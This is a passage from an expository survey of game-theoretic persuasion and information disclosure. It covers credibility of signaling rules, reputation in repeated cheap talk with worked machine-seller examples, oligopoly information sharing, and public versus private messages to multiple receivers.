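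The ability to run secret experiments does no harm if the receiver knows how many the sender could have run. The sender can run that many uninformative experiments and publish all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. But if the receiver is unsure of the number, it can't distinguish a sender with no more results to show from one that is hiding some.

Even then, the sender may be able to get its commitment payoff, depending on the beliefs its best rule produces. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if no type the receiver still considers possible would gain by proving its type. Both beliefs in the prosecutor's problem are credible, because the prosecutor already gets a conviction at one and the defendant is certainly innocent at the other. Suppose higher states lead to higher actions and the sender prefers higher actions. Then the sender can get its commitment payoff,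 whatever the receiver thinks about the sender's capacity, if and only if every belief its best rule produces is credible.

In one example, a product is good or bad. The receiver takes action 0 if its belief that the product is good is below 1/3, action 2 if it is from 1/3 to 2/3, and action 3 if it is higher. The sender's payoff equals the action. From a prior of 1/4, the best rule under commitment produces beliefs of 0 and 1/3 and gives the sender 1.5. But the belief of 1/3 is not credible, because a sender that could prove the product good would do so to raise the action from 2 to 3.

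Suppose the sender can run one secret experiment with probability 1/2 and none otherwise. A formula by Dai and colleagues then gives 1.3125 as the sender's best equilibrium payoff.

1. Every good product and 5/12 of bad ones pass the public test, which raises the belief to 4/9. With full commitment, 2/3 of bad products would pass.
2. If the sender can run another test, it runs one that good products always pass and bad ones pass with probability 2/5. It publishes only passes.
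3. A second pass raises the belief to 2/3. If the sender publishes nothing more, the belief falls to 1/3, because the sender may have hidden a failure.

The public test has to be stricter so that the receiver still takes action 2 when the sender publishes nothing more. Being able to publish more therefore lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1875, and the sender would give up this ability if it could.

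The loss can persist when the sender might have any of many capacities. A sender that can run one more experiment than another can copy everything the other does, then run a test that reveals the state and publish the result only when it helps. If beliefs that are not credible arise often enough, each extra experiment raises the sender's payoff by at least some fixed amount. Payoffs have an upper limit, so these gains cannot continue across many capacities, and the sender must use a rule that produces such beliefs less often. If the receiver is nearly sure of the sender's capacity, some equilibrium comes close to the commitment payoff. But if the capacity has no upper limit, another equilibrium gives the sender only its full-disclosure payoff. In an earlier version of the work, Dai and colleagues find that the results also hold if the sender learns its capacity before choosing the public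 experiment.

These conclusions depend on how the receiver treats unexpected evidence. Dai and colleagues assume that the receiver always accepts proof. A related model by Itai Arieli and Colin Stewart uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, under which the receiver may disbelieve conclusive proof that it did not expect to see. The sender then has less reason to reveal more, and at least one equilibrium gives the sender the full commitment payoff.

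### When the receiver can check only frequencies

The public can often see how many students get each grade, or how many bonds get each rating, but not whether each student or bond got the right one. *Credible Persuasion* calls a rule credible if the sender cannot gain by reassigning messages while keeping their overall frequencies the same. This condition on rules is separate from Dai and colleagues' concept of credible beliefs.

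With two states and two actions, we can test a rule by imagining a swap. Suppose the receiver buys after one message and not after the other, and the rule gives the first message to some high-quality items and the second to some low-quality ones. Exchanging the messages of one item from each group does not change the frequencies, so the rule is credible only if

w(high, buy) + w(low, not buy) ≥ w(high, not buy) + w(low, buy).

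Xiao Lin and Ce Liu compare a car dealer and a school. In both cases, 30% of the items are high quality, and the receiver wants an item if it is at least as likely to be high quality as low quality. Under commitment, the sender's best rule is to pass all the high-quality items and 3/7 of the others.

| | Payoff, high quality accepted | Payoff, high quality rejected | Payoff, low quality accepted | Payoff, low quality rejected | Is the rule credible? |
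|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No, because 2 + 0 < 1 + 2 |
| School | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes, because 2 + 0 > 0 + 1 |

Under its best rule, a dealer with 100 cars sells 60 and earns 120. It could instead pass 60 bad cars and keep all 30 good ones. Buyers would still see 60 passes and 40 failures, but the dealer would earn an extra 30 from the cars it kept. Because buyers expect this, the dealer can't sell any cars under a credible rule. The school has no reason to make a similar swap, because it gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one.

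Lin and Liu also show that if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, every rule is credible. The sender's payoff then depends only on how often it sends each message, which the receiver can check. A single job candidate has no record of messages to check, unlike an agency that places many candidates. The rule that gives the candidate 2.8 would therefore hold for such an agency if it had the same preferences and employers could see how often it says "field".

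## Making a signaling rule credible through repetition

A sender that faces a series of receivers has a reason to follow its rule even without being bound to it, because receivers who notice a lie can stop listening. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask when this threat can replace commitment. Their main example is the machine seller with a few changes. Each week the seller has a new machine, which is good with probability 1/3 independently of earlier machines, and meets a new buyer who cares only about that week's purchase. Each buyer then posts a review, which is correct with probability r. Later buyers can read all past messages and reviews.

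As before, buyers purchase only if their belief is at least 1/2. The seller makes a sale with probability 2/3 if it can commit to a signaling rule, but sells nothing through one-shot cheap talk.

### What punishment costs

Suppose buyers expect honest recommendations but ignore the seller for several weeks whenever a recommended machine gets a bad review. A false recommendation earns the seller 1 now and leads to a bad review with probability r. The seller therefore has no reason to lie if each bad review costs it 1/r in later sales.

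An honest seller also gets bad reviews, because buyers misjudge good machines with probability 1 − r. Recommending a good machine is therefore worth only 1 − (1 − r)/r, and the seller's average payoff per week is

1/3 × [1 − (1 − r)/r] = (2r − 1)/(3r).

This is 1/3 when reviews are perfect, 0.25 when r = 0.8, and 0 when reviews are no better than coin tosses. At r = 0.8, a bad review has to cost the seller 1.25, which for a very patient seller means five weeks without sales. An honest seller trades for an average of 15 weeks before getting an undeserved bad review. It makes five sales in those 15 weeks and none in the next five, which averages 0.25 a week.

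With perfect reviews, an honest seller never suffers the punishment, but it earns only half of the commitment payoff. It can't earn more by also recommending half of the bad machines. Buyers would accept that rule, but a seller that recommends only some bad machines must be indifferent between recommending one and not. The punishment for each false recommendation must therefore cost the seller exactly the 1 it earns from the sale. Buyers can't excuse the lies that the rule allows, because they can't tell them from the lies of a seller that always lies. On average, the seller would make two sales in three weeks of trading, one of them a bad machine, and then sell nothing for three weeks. It would still earn 1/3 a week, and the buyers' average gain would fall from 1/3 to 0.

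Best and Quigley show that the same loss arises in general. If a type sends several messages, future punishment must cancel the extra payoff from every message except the worst one. When receivers observe past states perfectly, a very patient sender therefore chooses its rule to maximize the second expression in this table.

| Setting | What the sender maximizes | Machine seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
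| Commitment | Σ_k p(k) × (average of v(p_s) over the messages type k sends) | 2/3 |
| Repetition, perfect reviews | Σ_k p(k) × (lowest v(p_s) among the messages type k sends) | 1/3 |
| One round of cheap talk | Lowest v(p_s) among all messages | 0 |

The first two expressions are equal if each type sends only one message. Best and Quigley prove that, apart from knife-edge cases, a patient sender can earn its commitment payoff if and only if reviews are perfect and the best rule assigns one message to each state.

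Such a rule need not reveal everything. Suppose there are three equally common grades of machine, from which buyers gain 1, lose 1 and lose 3. Under the best rule, the seller recommends the top two grades and never the third, so buyers break even and the seller makes a sale with probability 2/3. If reviews reveal the grade, buyers need to punish the seller only for recommending the worst grade. The seller never does this under the rule, so it gets its full commitment payoff.

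### Recording the coin toss or hiding the reviews

Buyers could excuse the lies that a random rule allows if they could check the randomization. Best and Quigley imagine a seller that shakes a coin in a cup and looks at it before learning the machine's quality. The seller recommends every good machine, but recommends a bad one only if the coin shows heads. The buyer lifts the cup after deciding whether to buy, and posts the result with the review. Later buyers punish the seller for a bad review only if the coin showed tails.

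With perfect reviews, the seller is never punished and earns 2/3. With r = 0.8 it earns 0.625, because undeserved bad reviews now matter only half the time. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that revealing the coin truthfully is against the seller's interest, so the device still requires commitment. If the buyer lifts the cup, the seller cannot misreport the coin, but someone still has to make sure the seller doesn't touch the cup.

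Best and Quigley's other device is a review aggregator, such as a shopping website, that publishes only a rating of "good" or "bad". At the end of a long phase with a good rating, the aggregator counts the bad reviews. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed number of periods, during which buyers ignore the seller. Otherwise, the rating stays good for another phase. Buyers see the current rating but no individual reviews, and they don't know when the next count is due.

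Testing many reviews together averages out the errors. Suppose r = 0.8 and the seller fails the test if it has 300 or more bad reviews after 900 periods. If the seller recommends 41% of bad machines, it expects about 257 bad reviews and fails fewer than one test in a thousand. If the test instead covers 90,000 periods, with a limit of 30,000 bad reviews, the seller can recommend 49% of bad machines at a similar risk of failing. It then makes a sale with probability 0.66, close to the commitment payoff of 2/3.

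The test would not work if buyers could see the reviews. A seller that has had few bad machines can lie more near the end of a phase without failing the test, and at some point it will recommend everything. A buyer who knew the seller had reached that point would ignore the recommendation. Buyers who don't know how far along the phase is can respond only to the seller's average behavior, and on average its recommendations are worth following.

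In the published version, Best and Quigley (2024) find that coarse summary statistics can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including the outcome under commitment. The aggregator must still run the test as announced and keep the details secret, so it needs the commitment that the seller lacks. It can also choose whom to favor. A test that allows almost no lies gives the seller and the buyers about 1/3 each, while one that allows the seller's favorite rule leaves the buyers with almost nothing.

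A 2002 change in American financial regulation provides some evidence on aggregate records. The National Association of Securities Dealers, the industry's self-regulatory body, began requiring brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. Best and Quigley cite research showing that "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% and that prices responded more strongly to them. Their model predicts both effects, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in the industry as the cause.

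### A small chance that the seller is bound to its rule

So far, buyers have been certain that the seller will maximize its own payoff. Suppose they instead think there is a small probability μ that the seller is a commitment type, which always follows a certain rule. An ordinary seller can imitate this type. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved, in articles from 1989 and 1992, that a patient player can get almost as high a payoff this way as by being bound to the rule. This holds in every equilibrium, however small μ is, as long as opponents can distinguish the rule from others by what they observe.

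The proof limits how often opponents can mispredict a player who copies the rule. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) derives a simpler limit than the one mentioned in the section on beliefs. It uses relative entropy, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes that follow another. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) sets out the argument.

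1. Let P be the probability of some sequence of observations if the seller follows the rule, and Q the probability that buyers give it. Buyers think the seller is bound to the rule with probability μ, so Q is at least μP.
2. It follows that ln(P/Q) is never more than −ln μ. Its average when the seller follows the rule is the relative entropy, so that is at most −ln μ too.
3. The relative entropy of the whole sequence is the sum of the expected errors in predicting each period from the ones before it. These errors therefore add up to at most −ln μ, however long the game lasts.

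If μ is 1%, the total prediction error is at most 4.6. In the machine seller example, suppose the quality of every machine becomes public at the end of the week. Buyers refuse a recommended machine only if they think it is more likely to be bad than good. If the seller is copying a rule under which recommendations are worth following, buyers who refuse make a prediction error of at least a certain size. The number of weeks in which they refuse is therefore, on average, at most 4.6 divided by that size.

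| Share of bad machines the rule recommends | Payoff once buyers trust the seller | Smallest error when buyers refuse | Most weeks of refusal, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.405 | 11 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.0134 | 343 |
| 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.00013 | 34,500 |

A more profitable rule takes longer to establish because it is harder to distinguish from one that buyers should ignore. Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.999. If buyers think the seller might be bound to the 40% rule, the seller can secure at least 0.42 by copying that rule, even if all the refusals come first. This is more than the 1/3 it could earn from perfect reviews alone. For the 49% rule, the same calculation gives a guaranteed payoff of almost nothing. A seller with a discount factor much closer to 1 could wait for the 49% rule to be established and still profit from it.

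The guarantee depends on buyers learning about machines that nobody bought. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which a customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm then chooses how much effort to exert. Customers who don't buy learn nothing about the firm's effort, so the firm can be stuck with no sales even if customers think it might be committed to working hard. The same can happen to a seller whose only public record is its buyers' reviews.

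### How a seller uses its reputation

A 1% chance of being bound can be worth a lot, even though a seller that follows a random rule must still be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) explain why in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* by computing the seller's best equilibria. In their model, buyers learn each past state and message, and the seller may be a commitment type that sometimes lies when the state is bad.

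Suppose the commitment type recommends 20% of bad machines, an ordinary seller recommends 50%, and buyers think the two types equally likely. If the seller admits that a machine is bad, the probability that it is the commitment type rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If it lies, the probability falls to 0.29. Lying therefore brings a sale now but a worse reputation than honesty would, and the seller can be indifferent between the two even if buyers never go through a period of ignoring it.

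Mathevet and colleagues divide reputations into three regions.

- At low reputations, the change in reputation is too small to make up for the lost sale. Equilibrium then requires some wasteful punishment for lying, as in the game without commitment types.
- At middling reputations, the change in reputation is enough, so nothing is wasted.
- At very high reputations, an ordinary seller lies about every bad machine, and buyers still follow its advice because they are almost sure that it is the commitment type.

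As the seller becomes more patient, it behaves at almost all reputations as it does in the middle region, lying about as often as it would under its best rule with commitment. In the machine example, it recommends about half of all bad machines, even if the commitment type recommends only 20% of them. The proof assumes that a patient seller lies more often when its reputation is better, which was true in all but one of the combinations of prior and commitment type that Mathevet and colleagues computed.

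They also find that a seller shouldn't copy a type that is too close to the ideal rule. For any fixed discount factor, a seller that copies such a type earns no more than it could without a reputation, unless its reputation is already extremely good. The last row of the table above suggests that this is because buyers need a very long time to distinguish a rule that only just deserves their trust from one that doesn't.

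### Why reputations fade

An ordinary seller lies more often than the commitment type it copies, so buyers eventually learn that it is ordinary. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that this happens in a wide range of games where opponents observe a player's actions imperfectly. If the seller is ordinary, the probability buyers assign to the commitment type converges to 0. The result requires that each side could identify the other's behavior from enough observations, and that the seller would want to deviate if buyers trusted it completely.

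To see why, suppose the reputation lasted. Buyers who had watched the seller for a long time without identifying its type would have to expect both types to behave almost identically. One more lie would then barely change their beliefs, so an ordinary seller would gain by lying. But if it lies more often than the commitment type, buyers can eventually tell the two apart.

This can happen even if buyers see every message and every machine's quality, because a single lie does not prove that the seller has broken a random rule. A single lie is proof if the rule allows no lies, so a seller following such a rule may have reason never to lie.

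The payoff guarantee can hold even if the reputation eventually fades, because the reputation can last for most of the time that matters to the seller. With a discount factor of 0.999, the first 4,600 weeks carry 99% of the weight in the seller's payoff. Mailath and Samuelson also survey models in which reputations last indefinitely, for instance because customers see only part of the record or because the firm's type changes occasionally.

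### Sellers who dislike lying

A seller may also have a reputation to protect if buyers don't know how much it dislikes lying. In Pei's model, no seller is bound to a rule. Each has a private cost of lying, c, which is less than its payoff of 1 from a sale, so every seller would lie to a buyer who trusted it completely. Buyers see all past messages and states.

If the highest cost that buyers consider possible is C, the most that a very patient seller with cost c can earn in equilibrium is

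p × [1 + (C − c) / (2p + C(1 − 2p))],

where p is the share of good machines. With p = 1/3 and c = 0.1, this is 0.49 if C is 0.5 and 0.61 if C is 0.9. It approaches 0.63, the seller's commitment payoff after lying costs, as C approaches 1. Pei (2023) explains that sellers prefer to imitate types with higher lying costs because buyers trust those types more. The type with the highest cost has nobody better to imitate, and earns 1/3, the same as if buyers knew its cost.

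A seller with a lower cost of lying does not get this payoff by following its best commitment rule every week. With two types of seller, if the lower-cost type were willing to mix between lying and honesty after every history, always telling the truth would be one of its best strategies. The higher-cost type gains less from each lie, so it would strictly prefer to tell the truth every time. The first lie would therefore reveal the lower-cost type, which would lose the benefit of buyers' uncertainty. Pei's equilibria avoid this because the higher-cost type sometimes lies too, so a seller that has lied can rebuild its reputation.

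Buyers may also think that the seller could be "ethical", meaning that it would rather lose a sale than lie to make it. This belief can hurt a less scrupulous seller. Ethical types with a moderate aversion to lying can imitate one with a very strong aversion, so an equilibrium has to offer them more, which limits how often they can lie. Other sellers then have fewer chances to lie without standing out.

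Unlike the guarantee with commitment types, Pei's formula gives the best equilibrium payoff, and buyers and sellers might settle on a worse one.

### When buyers see only past messages

Buyers often know what a seller has said without knowing whether it was true. Suppose the seller copies the 40% rule, recommending every good machine and 40% of bad ones, or 60% of all machines. A seller that recommends 60% of machines at random produces the same record, but its recommendations carry no information about quality. Even buyers who could predict future messages perfectly would not know which rule the seller follows, so the argument from prediction errors gives no guarantee in this case.

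Luo and Wolitzky (2025) show in *Marginal Reputation* that a reputation for sending messages in the right proportions can be enough to make a signaling rule credible. Their main condition is that the rule must be "confound-defeating", meaning that it gives the seller a strictly higher payoff than any other way of sending messages in the same proportions, however buyers might reasonably respond to those proportions. An ordinary seller using a different rule could therefore earn more by switching to this one, without changing its public record. Buyers can then infer that an ordinary seller with the right proportions is following the right rule.

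Ordinary cheap talk fails this test because the seller does not care which machines it recommends, as long as buyers respond in the same way. But a very small lying cost is enough. The 40% rule produces a false recommendation in 27% of weeks, compared with 40% for random recommendations, and no other rule that recommends 60% of machines involves as few lies. If buyers think the seller might be bound to the 40% rule, a patient seller can secure almost all of the rule's payoff in every equilibrium, even though nobody checks the machines.

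It matters which action the player would rather avoid. In another of Luo and Wolitzky's examples, a country wants a reputation for fighting if and only if it is attacked. It correctly detects its neighbor's action with probability p, and later neighbors see only whether it fought. The country always prefers not to fight, but fighting at the right times gives it a better reputation.

| Country's payoff | No attack detected | Attack detected |
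|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fight | 1 | y |
| Fights | x | 0 |

Fighting lowers the country's payoff by 1 − x when it has detected no attack and by y when it has. If y is smaller, a country that has to fight a certain share of the time prefers to do so after detecting attacks. With p = 0.9, x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, a patient country can secure a payoff of 0.9 by deterring attacks. If x is 0.7 instead, fighting lowers its payoff less when it has detected no attack. Neighbors then don't read a record of fighting as a sign of retaliation, and the country gets only about 0.55 if they think it is very unlikely to be bound to a rule.

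Luo and Wolitzky's result has two further limits. First, it requires that buyers not give too much weight to other commitment types with the same message frequencies. If buyers were sure that the seller was bound either to the 40% rule or to random recommendations, they would buy only if the 40% rule were at least three times as likely. Seeing more messages would not change these odds, because both types send each message with the same frequency.

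The second limit is that a small lying cost supports a rule only if we can order the states and messages so that the sender never sends a lower message in a higher state. This condition allows every rule that assigns one message to each state, as well as the machine seller's rule, under which only bad machines get both messages. It excludes rules that use the same two messages in two different states, such as the one that splits a belief of 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4 in Forges's example with four actions.

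Patience helps the sender less when buyers see only messages and there are no commitment types or lying costs. Pei reports that Aditya Kuvalekar, Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos showed that this kind of repeated communication is equivalent to a single round of cheap talk in which the sender can also burn a limited amount of money.

### Testing message frequencies when both sides are patient

A patient receiver can use the same record of messages even when it knows the sender's type. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2010) studies a sender that reports a changing state to one long-lived receiver. The receiver never observes its payoffs, so it can check only how often the sender sends each message.

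In their example, the state is Left or Right with equal probability, drawn independently each period, and the receiver chooses Left or Right. When one of the parameters is 1.5, the payoffs are as follows.

| | State Left: Left | State Left: Right | State Right: Left | State Right: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Receiver | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the sender and receiver play once, the sender always wants the receiver to choose Right, so the receiver ignores the sender's messages and chooses Right. The sender gets 2 and the receiver gets 1. If they play repeatedly, the receiver can divide time into blocks of, say, 100 periods. In each block, it follows the sender's reports until it has heard one report 50 times, then plays the other action for the rest of the block.

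The sender now gets each action 50 times, whatever it reports, and can change only their order. Matching both actions to the states earns it 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 over two periods, while mismatching both earns 2 + 1 = 3. A patient sender therefore does best to report truthfully most of the time. On average, an honest sender uses up one of its quotas about eight periods before the end of a 100-period block, and the receiver ignores its reports from then on. In a block of 10,000 periods, this happens about 80 periods before the end, so the share of ignored reports falls from 8% to 0.8%.

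The receiver's average payoff rises from 1 to nearly 1.5. The receiver has no reason to cheat by playing Right more often, because the sender would then send only meaningless messages for the rest of the game. The sender's payoff falls from 2 to about 1.75. A sender can therefore do worse in an equilibrium of the repeated game than in any equilibrium of the single game.

In general, Renault and colleagues ask whether an outcome meets two conditions.

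- Given how the receiver responds, the sender does at least as well by telling the truth as by any other way of sending each message equally often.
- The receiver gets at least as much as it would by ignoring the sender.

The first condition resembles the swap test for credible rules in the previous section, but here the receiver will also take actions that are bad for it in the current period, because it wants the reports to continue. Suppose the machine seller faces one patient buyer and slightly prefers selling good machines to selling bad ones. The seller can report every machine's quality honestly, and the buyer can buy all the good machines and 49% of the bad ones. The buyer still gains a little on average, and the seller makes a sale with probability 0.66. Both conditions hold, so the seller can get nearly its commitment payoff while always telling the buyer which machines are bad.

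A patient buyer can also punish the seller while losing less itself. Pei notes that a sender's punishment can then be a transfer to the receiver. For example, the buyer could refuse more of the bad machines for a while, gaining what the seller loses. Buyers who come only once would never knowingly buy a bad machine, so they can punish the seller only by ignoring it, which means they also miss the chance to buy good machines.

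Renault and colleagues find that when the state changes only through random shocks that replace it with a fresh draw, the payoffs patient players can reach depend on the long-run frequency of each state, not on the correlation between one period's state and the next. Chiara Margaria and Alex Smolin later showed that when the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, like the machine seller's, patient players can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it can secure alone. Juan Escobar and Juuso Toikka applied statistical tests of reports to games in which several players have changing private information, and showed that patient players can get close to efficient outcomes.

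### What receivers have to observe

The devices differ most in what receivers must know about the past. The payoffs below are for a very patient machine seller and leave out small lying costs except where c appears in the table.

| Device | What buyers must observe | Seller's payoff | In every equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reviews, 80% accurate | Past messages and reviews | At most 0.25 | No |
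| The same reviews with a coin and cup | Past messages, reviews and coin tosses | 0.625 | No |
| Review aggregator | The current rating, but not individual reviews | Nearly 2/3 | No |
| Possible commitment type | Past messages and the quality of every machine | Nearly 2/3 | Yes |
| Private lying cost c, highest possible cost near 1 | Past messages and the quality of every machine | Nearly (2 − c)/3 | No |
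| Possible commitment type and a small known lying cost | Past messages | Nearly 2/3 | Yes |
| Frequency test | Past messages, by one patient buyer | Nearly 2/3 | No |

In the rows marked "No", there is also an equilibrium in which the seller earns less, so buyers and sellers have to coordinate on the better one. In the rows marked "Yes", they don't have to coordinate, but buyers do have to believe from the start that a seller bound to the right rule might exist.

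## Disclosing to several opponents and between informed rivals

The test for whether a sender gains from disclosure also works when the receiver competes with the sender, but the sender's payoff at each belief then depends on how the two react to each other. With several receivers, who hears which message and what the receivers already know also matter.

### A firm that reveals its cost

Two firms sell the same product and choose their outputs at the same time, as in the Cournot model. The price is 12 minus total output. One firm produces at no cost. The other firm's unit cost is 1 or 5, with equal probability, and only that firm will learn which. Before learning its cost, it can commit to disclosing it.

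If the rival produces r, a firm with cost c earns (12 − r − q − c)q by producing q. Its best output is q = (12 − c − r)/2, which earns it q². The rival's best output is (12 − e)/2, where e is the output it expects from the firm. Solving these conditions together gives the following.

| | Cost is 1 | Cost is 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's output, cost secret | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rival's output, cost disclosed | 4.33 | 5.67 | 5 |
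| Firm's output, cost secret | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Firm's output, cost disclosed | 3.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Firm's profit, cost secret | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Firm's profit, cost disclosed | 11.11 | 0.44 | 5.78 |

Full disclosure raises the firm's expected profit from 5 to 5.78. If the rival believes that the cost is 1 with probability p, the firm's expected profit is (4 + 68p + 28p²)/9. This function is convex in p, so full disclosure is better than partial disclosure or none.

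The firm has to commit before it learns its cost, because disclosure lowers a high-cost firm's profit from 1 to 0.44. A firm that already knew its cost was 5 would refuse. It would rather claim a cost of 1, which would earn it 1.78 if the rival believed it, so cheap talk conveys nothing. A firm that can prove its cost doesn't need the commitment, since rivals take silence to mean a high cost, just as the buyer of machines took it to mean a bad machine. Currarini and Feri note in *Information sharing in oligopoly* that this inference may fail if rivals are unsure whether the firm knows its own cost.

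Regulators want to know whether information sharing is a sign of collusion. Here it isn't, since the firms still compete after the disclosure. The rival also gains, with its average profit rising from 25 to 25.44, but consumer surplus (the value consumers get beyond what they pay) falls slightly, from 25 to 24.72.

### Costs or demand, quantities or prices

Because the firm's profit is the square of its output, its average profit is the square of its average output plus the variance of its output. Disclosure leaves average output at 2 but increases the variance, because the rival cuts back when it learns that the firm's cost is low, and the firm then expands further.

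News about demand has the opposite effect. Suppose both firms produce at no cost, and the price is either 10 or 14 minus total output. If only one firm knows which, it produces 3 or 5 while its rival produces 4, and it earns 17 on average. If it tells the rival, each produces 3.33 or 4.67, and the first firm earns only 16.44 on average because the rival now produces more when demand is strong.

Both results reverse if firms set prices. In the right-hand column below, each firm's sales are 12 minus its own price plus its rival's price, with 10 or 14 in place of 12 when demand is uncertain.

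| What the firm knows | Expected profit when firms set quantities | Expected profit when firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cost (1 or 5) | Rises from 5 to 5.78 with disclosure | Falls from 122 to 121.4 |
| Demand (10 or 14) | Falls from 17 to 16.4 | Rises from 145 to 148 |

A price-setting rival that learns the firm's cost is low cuts its own price, which hurts the firm just when it earns the most on each sale. If the rival learns that demand is strong, it raises its price, which helps the firm.

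Gal-Or (1985) proved a general version of the result for quantity competition under uncertain demand in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*. When every firm has its own signal about demand, no firm shares its signal in the only equilibrium, however closely the signals are correlated. According to Kirby (1988), Xavier Vives showed in 1984 that the incentives also depend on whether firms set quantities or prices, whether the goods are substitutes or complements, and how different the products are.

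Raith (1996) brought most of these results into one model, which Currarini and Feri summarize as two effects. Rivals learn about the discloser's profit conditions, which helps the discloser. They may also learn about their own profit conditions, which helps the discloser if one firm's increase makes the others want to increase too, as with prices, and hurts it if the increase makes them want to cut back, as with quantities.

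Currarini and Feri conclude that the precision and correlation of the firms' signals matter more than the distinction between costs and demand. For example, a firm whose own customers will pay either 1 or 5 less than its rival's customers is in the same position as a firm with a cost of 1 or 5, so it gains from disclosure even though the uncertainty is about demand. Their version of the model leaves out price-setting firms with uncertain costs, which the first effect can harm, as in the table.

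### Sharing only with firms that share

When each firm knows something useful to the other, both may gain from exchanging information even if neither would disclose it alone. Suppose each firm's price is 100 + x + y, minus its own output and half of its rival's. Firm 1 knows x and firm 2 knows y. Each is independently 10 or −10 with equal probability, and production costs nothing. Firm 1's expected profit is as follows, and firm 2's is the same with the roles reversed.

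| | Firm 2 shares | Firm 2 conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares | 1,632 | 1,616 |
| Firm 1 conceals | 1,641 | 1,625 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm does better by concealing its data, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual sharing to mutual concealment. A trade association can solve the problem by giving data only to firms that contribute, and Kirby studies such an arrangement.

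Exchanging information is worthwhile only if competition is weak enough. In Raith's model, n firms have noisy signals about the same demand. Pooling all their signals raises profits if a unit of a rival's output lowers a firm's price by less than 2/(n + 1) times as much as a unit of the firm's own output does. The limit is 2/3 for two firms and 1/5 for nine. Li finds in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing* that concealment matters less as the total amount of information grows, because the outcome without sharing approaches the outcome with it.

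Even firms with identical products may share information in pairs. Currarini and Feri show that if the errors in firms' signals are correlated, two firms that compare signals can better predict what everyone else will produce. The other firms learn nothing from the exchange, so they do not adjust their output to it.

### When past output reveals the cost

In a repeated game, a commitment to disclose may add little to what rivals can learn for themselves. Suppose the two firms in the first example compete every week, the cost never changes, and each firm maximizes its current profit given what it knows. Without disclosure, the informed firm produces 3 or 1 in the first week. Even if its output is secret, the price of 4 or 6 reveals it. From the second week on, the rival knows the cost and the informed firm's expected profit is 5.78, so the commitment raises expected profit by 0.78 in the first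 week only.

A high-cost firm would not gain by trying to hide its cost here, however patient it is. If it produced 3 in the first week to hide its cost, it would lose 3 instead of earning 1. In the second week it would earn 1.78 instead of 0.44, but its output that week would reveal its high cost. To keep hiding it, the firm would have to sell at a price of 4.33, below its cost of 5.

The commitment is worth more if the cost changes. If a new cost is drawn at random every week, the commitment is worth 0.78 a week, because the rival can't infer the current cost from past output. If the cost stays the same each week with probability 0.9, the rival begins each week 90% sure of the cost, and the commitment is worth 28/9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.28 a week.

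### Public and private messages

A sender that faces several receivers can announce one message to all of them or send each a separate one. Suppose the seller of machines from earlier sections has two buyers. One buys if the probability of a good machine is at least 1/2, the other only if it is at least 4/5. The prior is 1/3, and the seller earns 1 from each sale.

With private messages, the seller can choose a rule for each buyer separately. It uses its usual rule with the first buyer and makes a sale with probability 2/3. It recommends every good machine and 1/8 of the bad ones to the second buyer and makes a sale with probability 5/12. It earns 1.08 in total. With public messages, both buyers hold the same belief, so the seller has to concavify the sum of its two payoff functions. Its best rule produces beliefs of 0 and 4/5, so either both buy or neither does, and it earns 0.83.

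In *Information spillover in multiple zero-sum games*, Pahl (2024) calls this difference a loss from information spillover. Public messages can never do better than private ones if the receivers don't affect one another and the sender adds up its payoffs, because the sender could always send everyone the same message privately. Pahl also reports a result by Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko which implies that, in problems like the seller's, a public rule is best only if all the receivers are equally hard to persuade.

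The comparison can change when receivers decide jointly. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, studies a committee voting on a proposal. Under private persuasion, each member sees a separate result drawn independently from the same experiment. Wang finds that the sender does at least as well by showing everyone all the results.

Suppose three jurors decide by majority, with the prosecutor's usual prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5. A public investigation leads to a conviction 60% of the time. If each juror instead privately sees an independently drawn result and votes accordingly, the prosecutor's best rule leads to a conviction only about 40% of the time. A juror's vote matters only when the other two disagree, so one of them has seen evidence of innocence. Private messages have other equilibria, including some in which a juror ignores the evidence, but none leads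 to a conviction more than 60% of the time. Wang's result depends on the independent draws, because a prosecutor who could coordinate the private messages could make them all the same.

Private messages can also keep receivers from crowding one another. Suppose drivers choose between two roads. Road B always takes 30 minutes. Road A takes 10 minutes plus 20 times the share of drivers who use it, and on half of all days an accident adds 40 minutes. If all drivers have the same information, the average trip takes 30 minutes whatever that information is, because drivers crowd onto road A until it saves no time.

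A traffic app can do better by telling a random half of the drivers to take road A on clear days and sending everyone else to road B. The drivers on road A take 20 minutes, and the average over all days falls to 27.5 minutes. Drivers sent to road B are willing to go because they think an accident has happened with probability 2/3, so they expect road A to take 40 minutes. In *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025) work out when private recommendations can achieve the best possible traffic flow in larger networks.

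### Information spillover in a repeated game

In a repeated game, a sender's actions against one opponent can inform another. In Pahl's example, the United States is negotiating with Russia and Iran, and may want to hide the size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran to strengthen its bargaining position.

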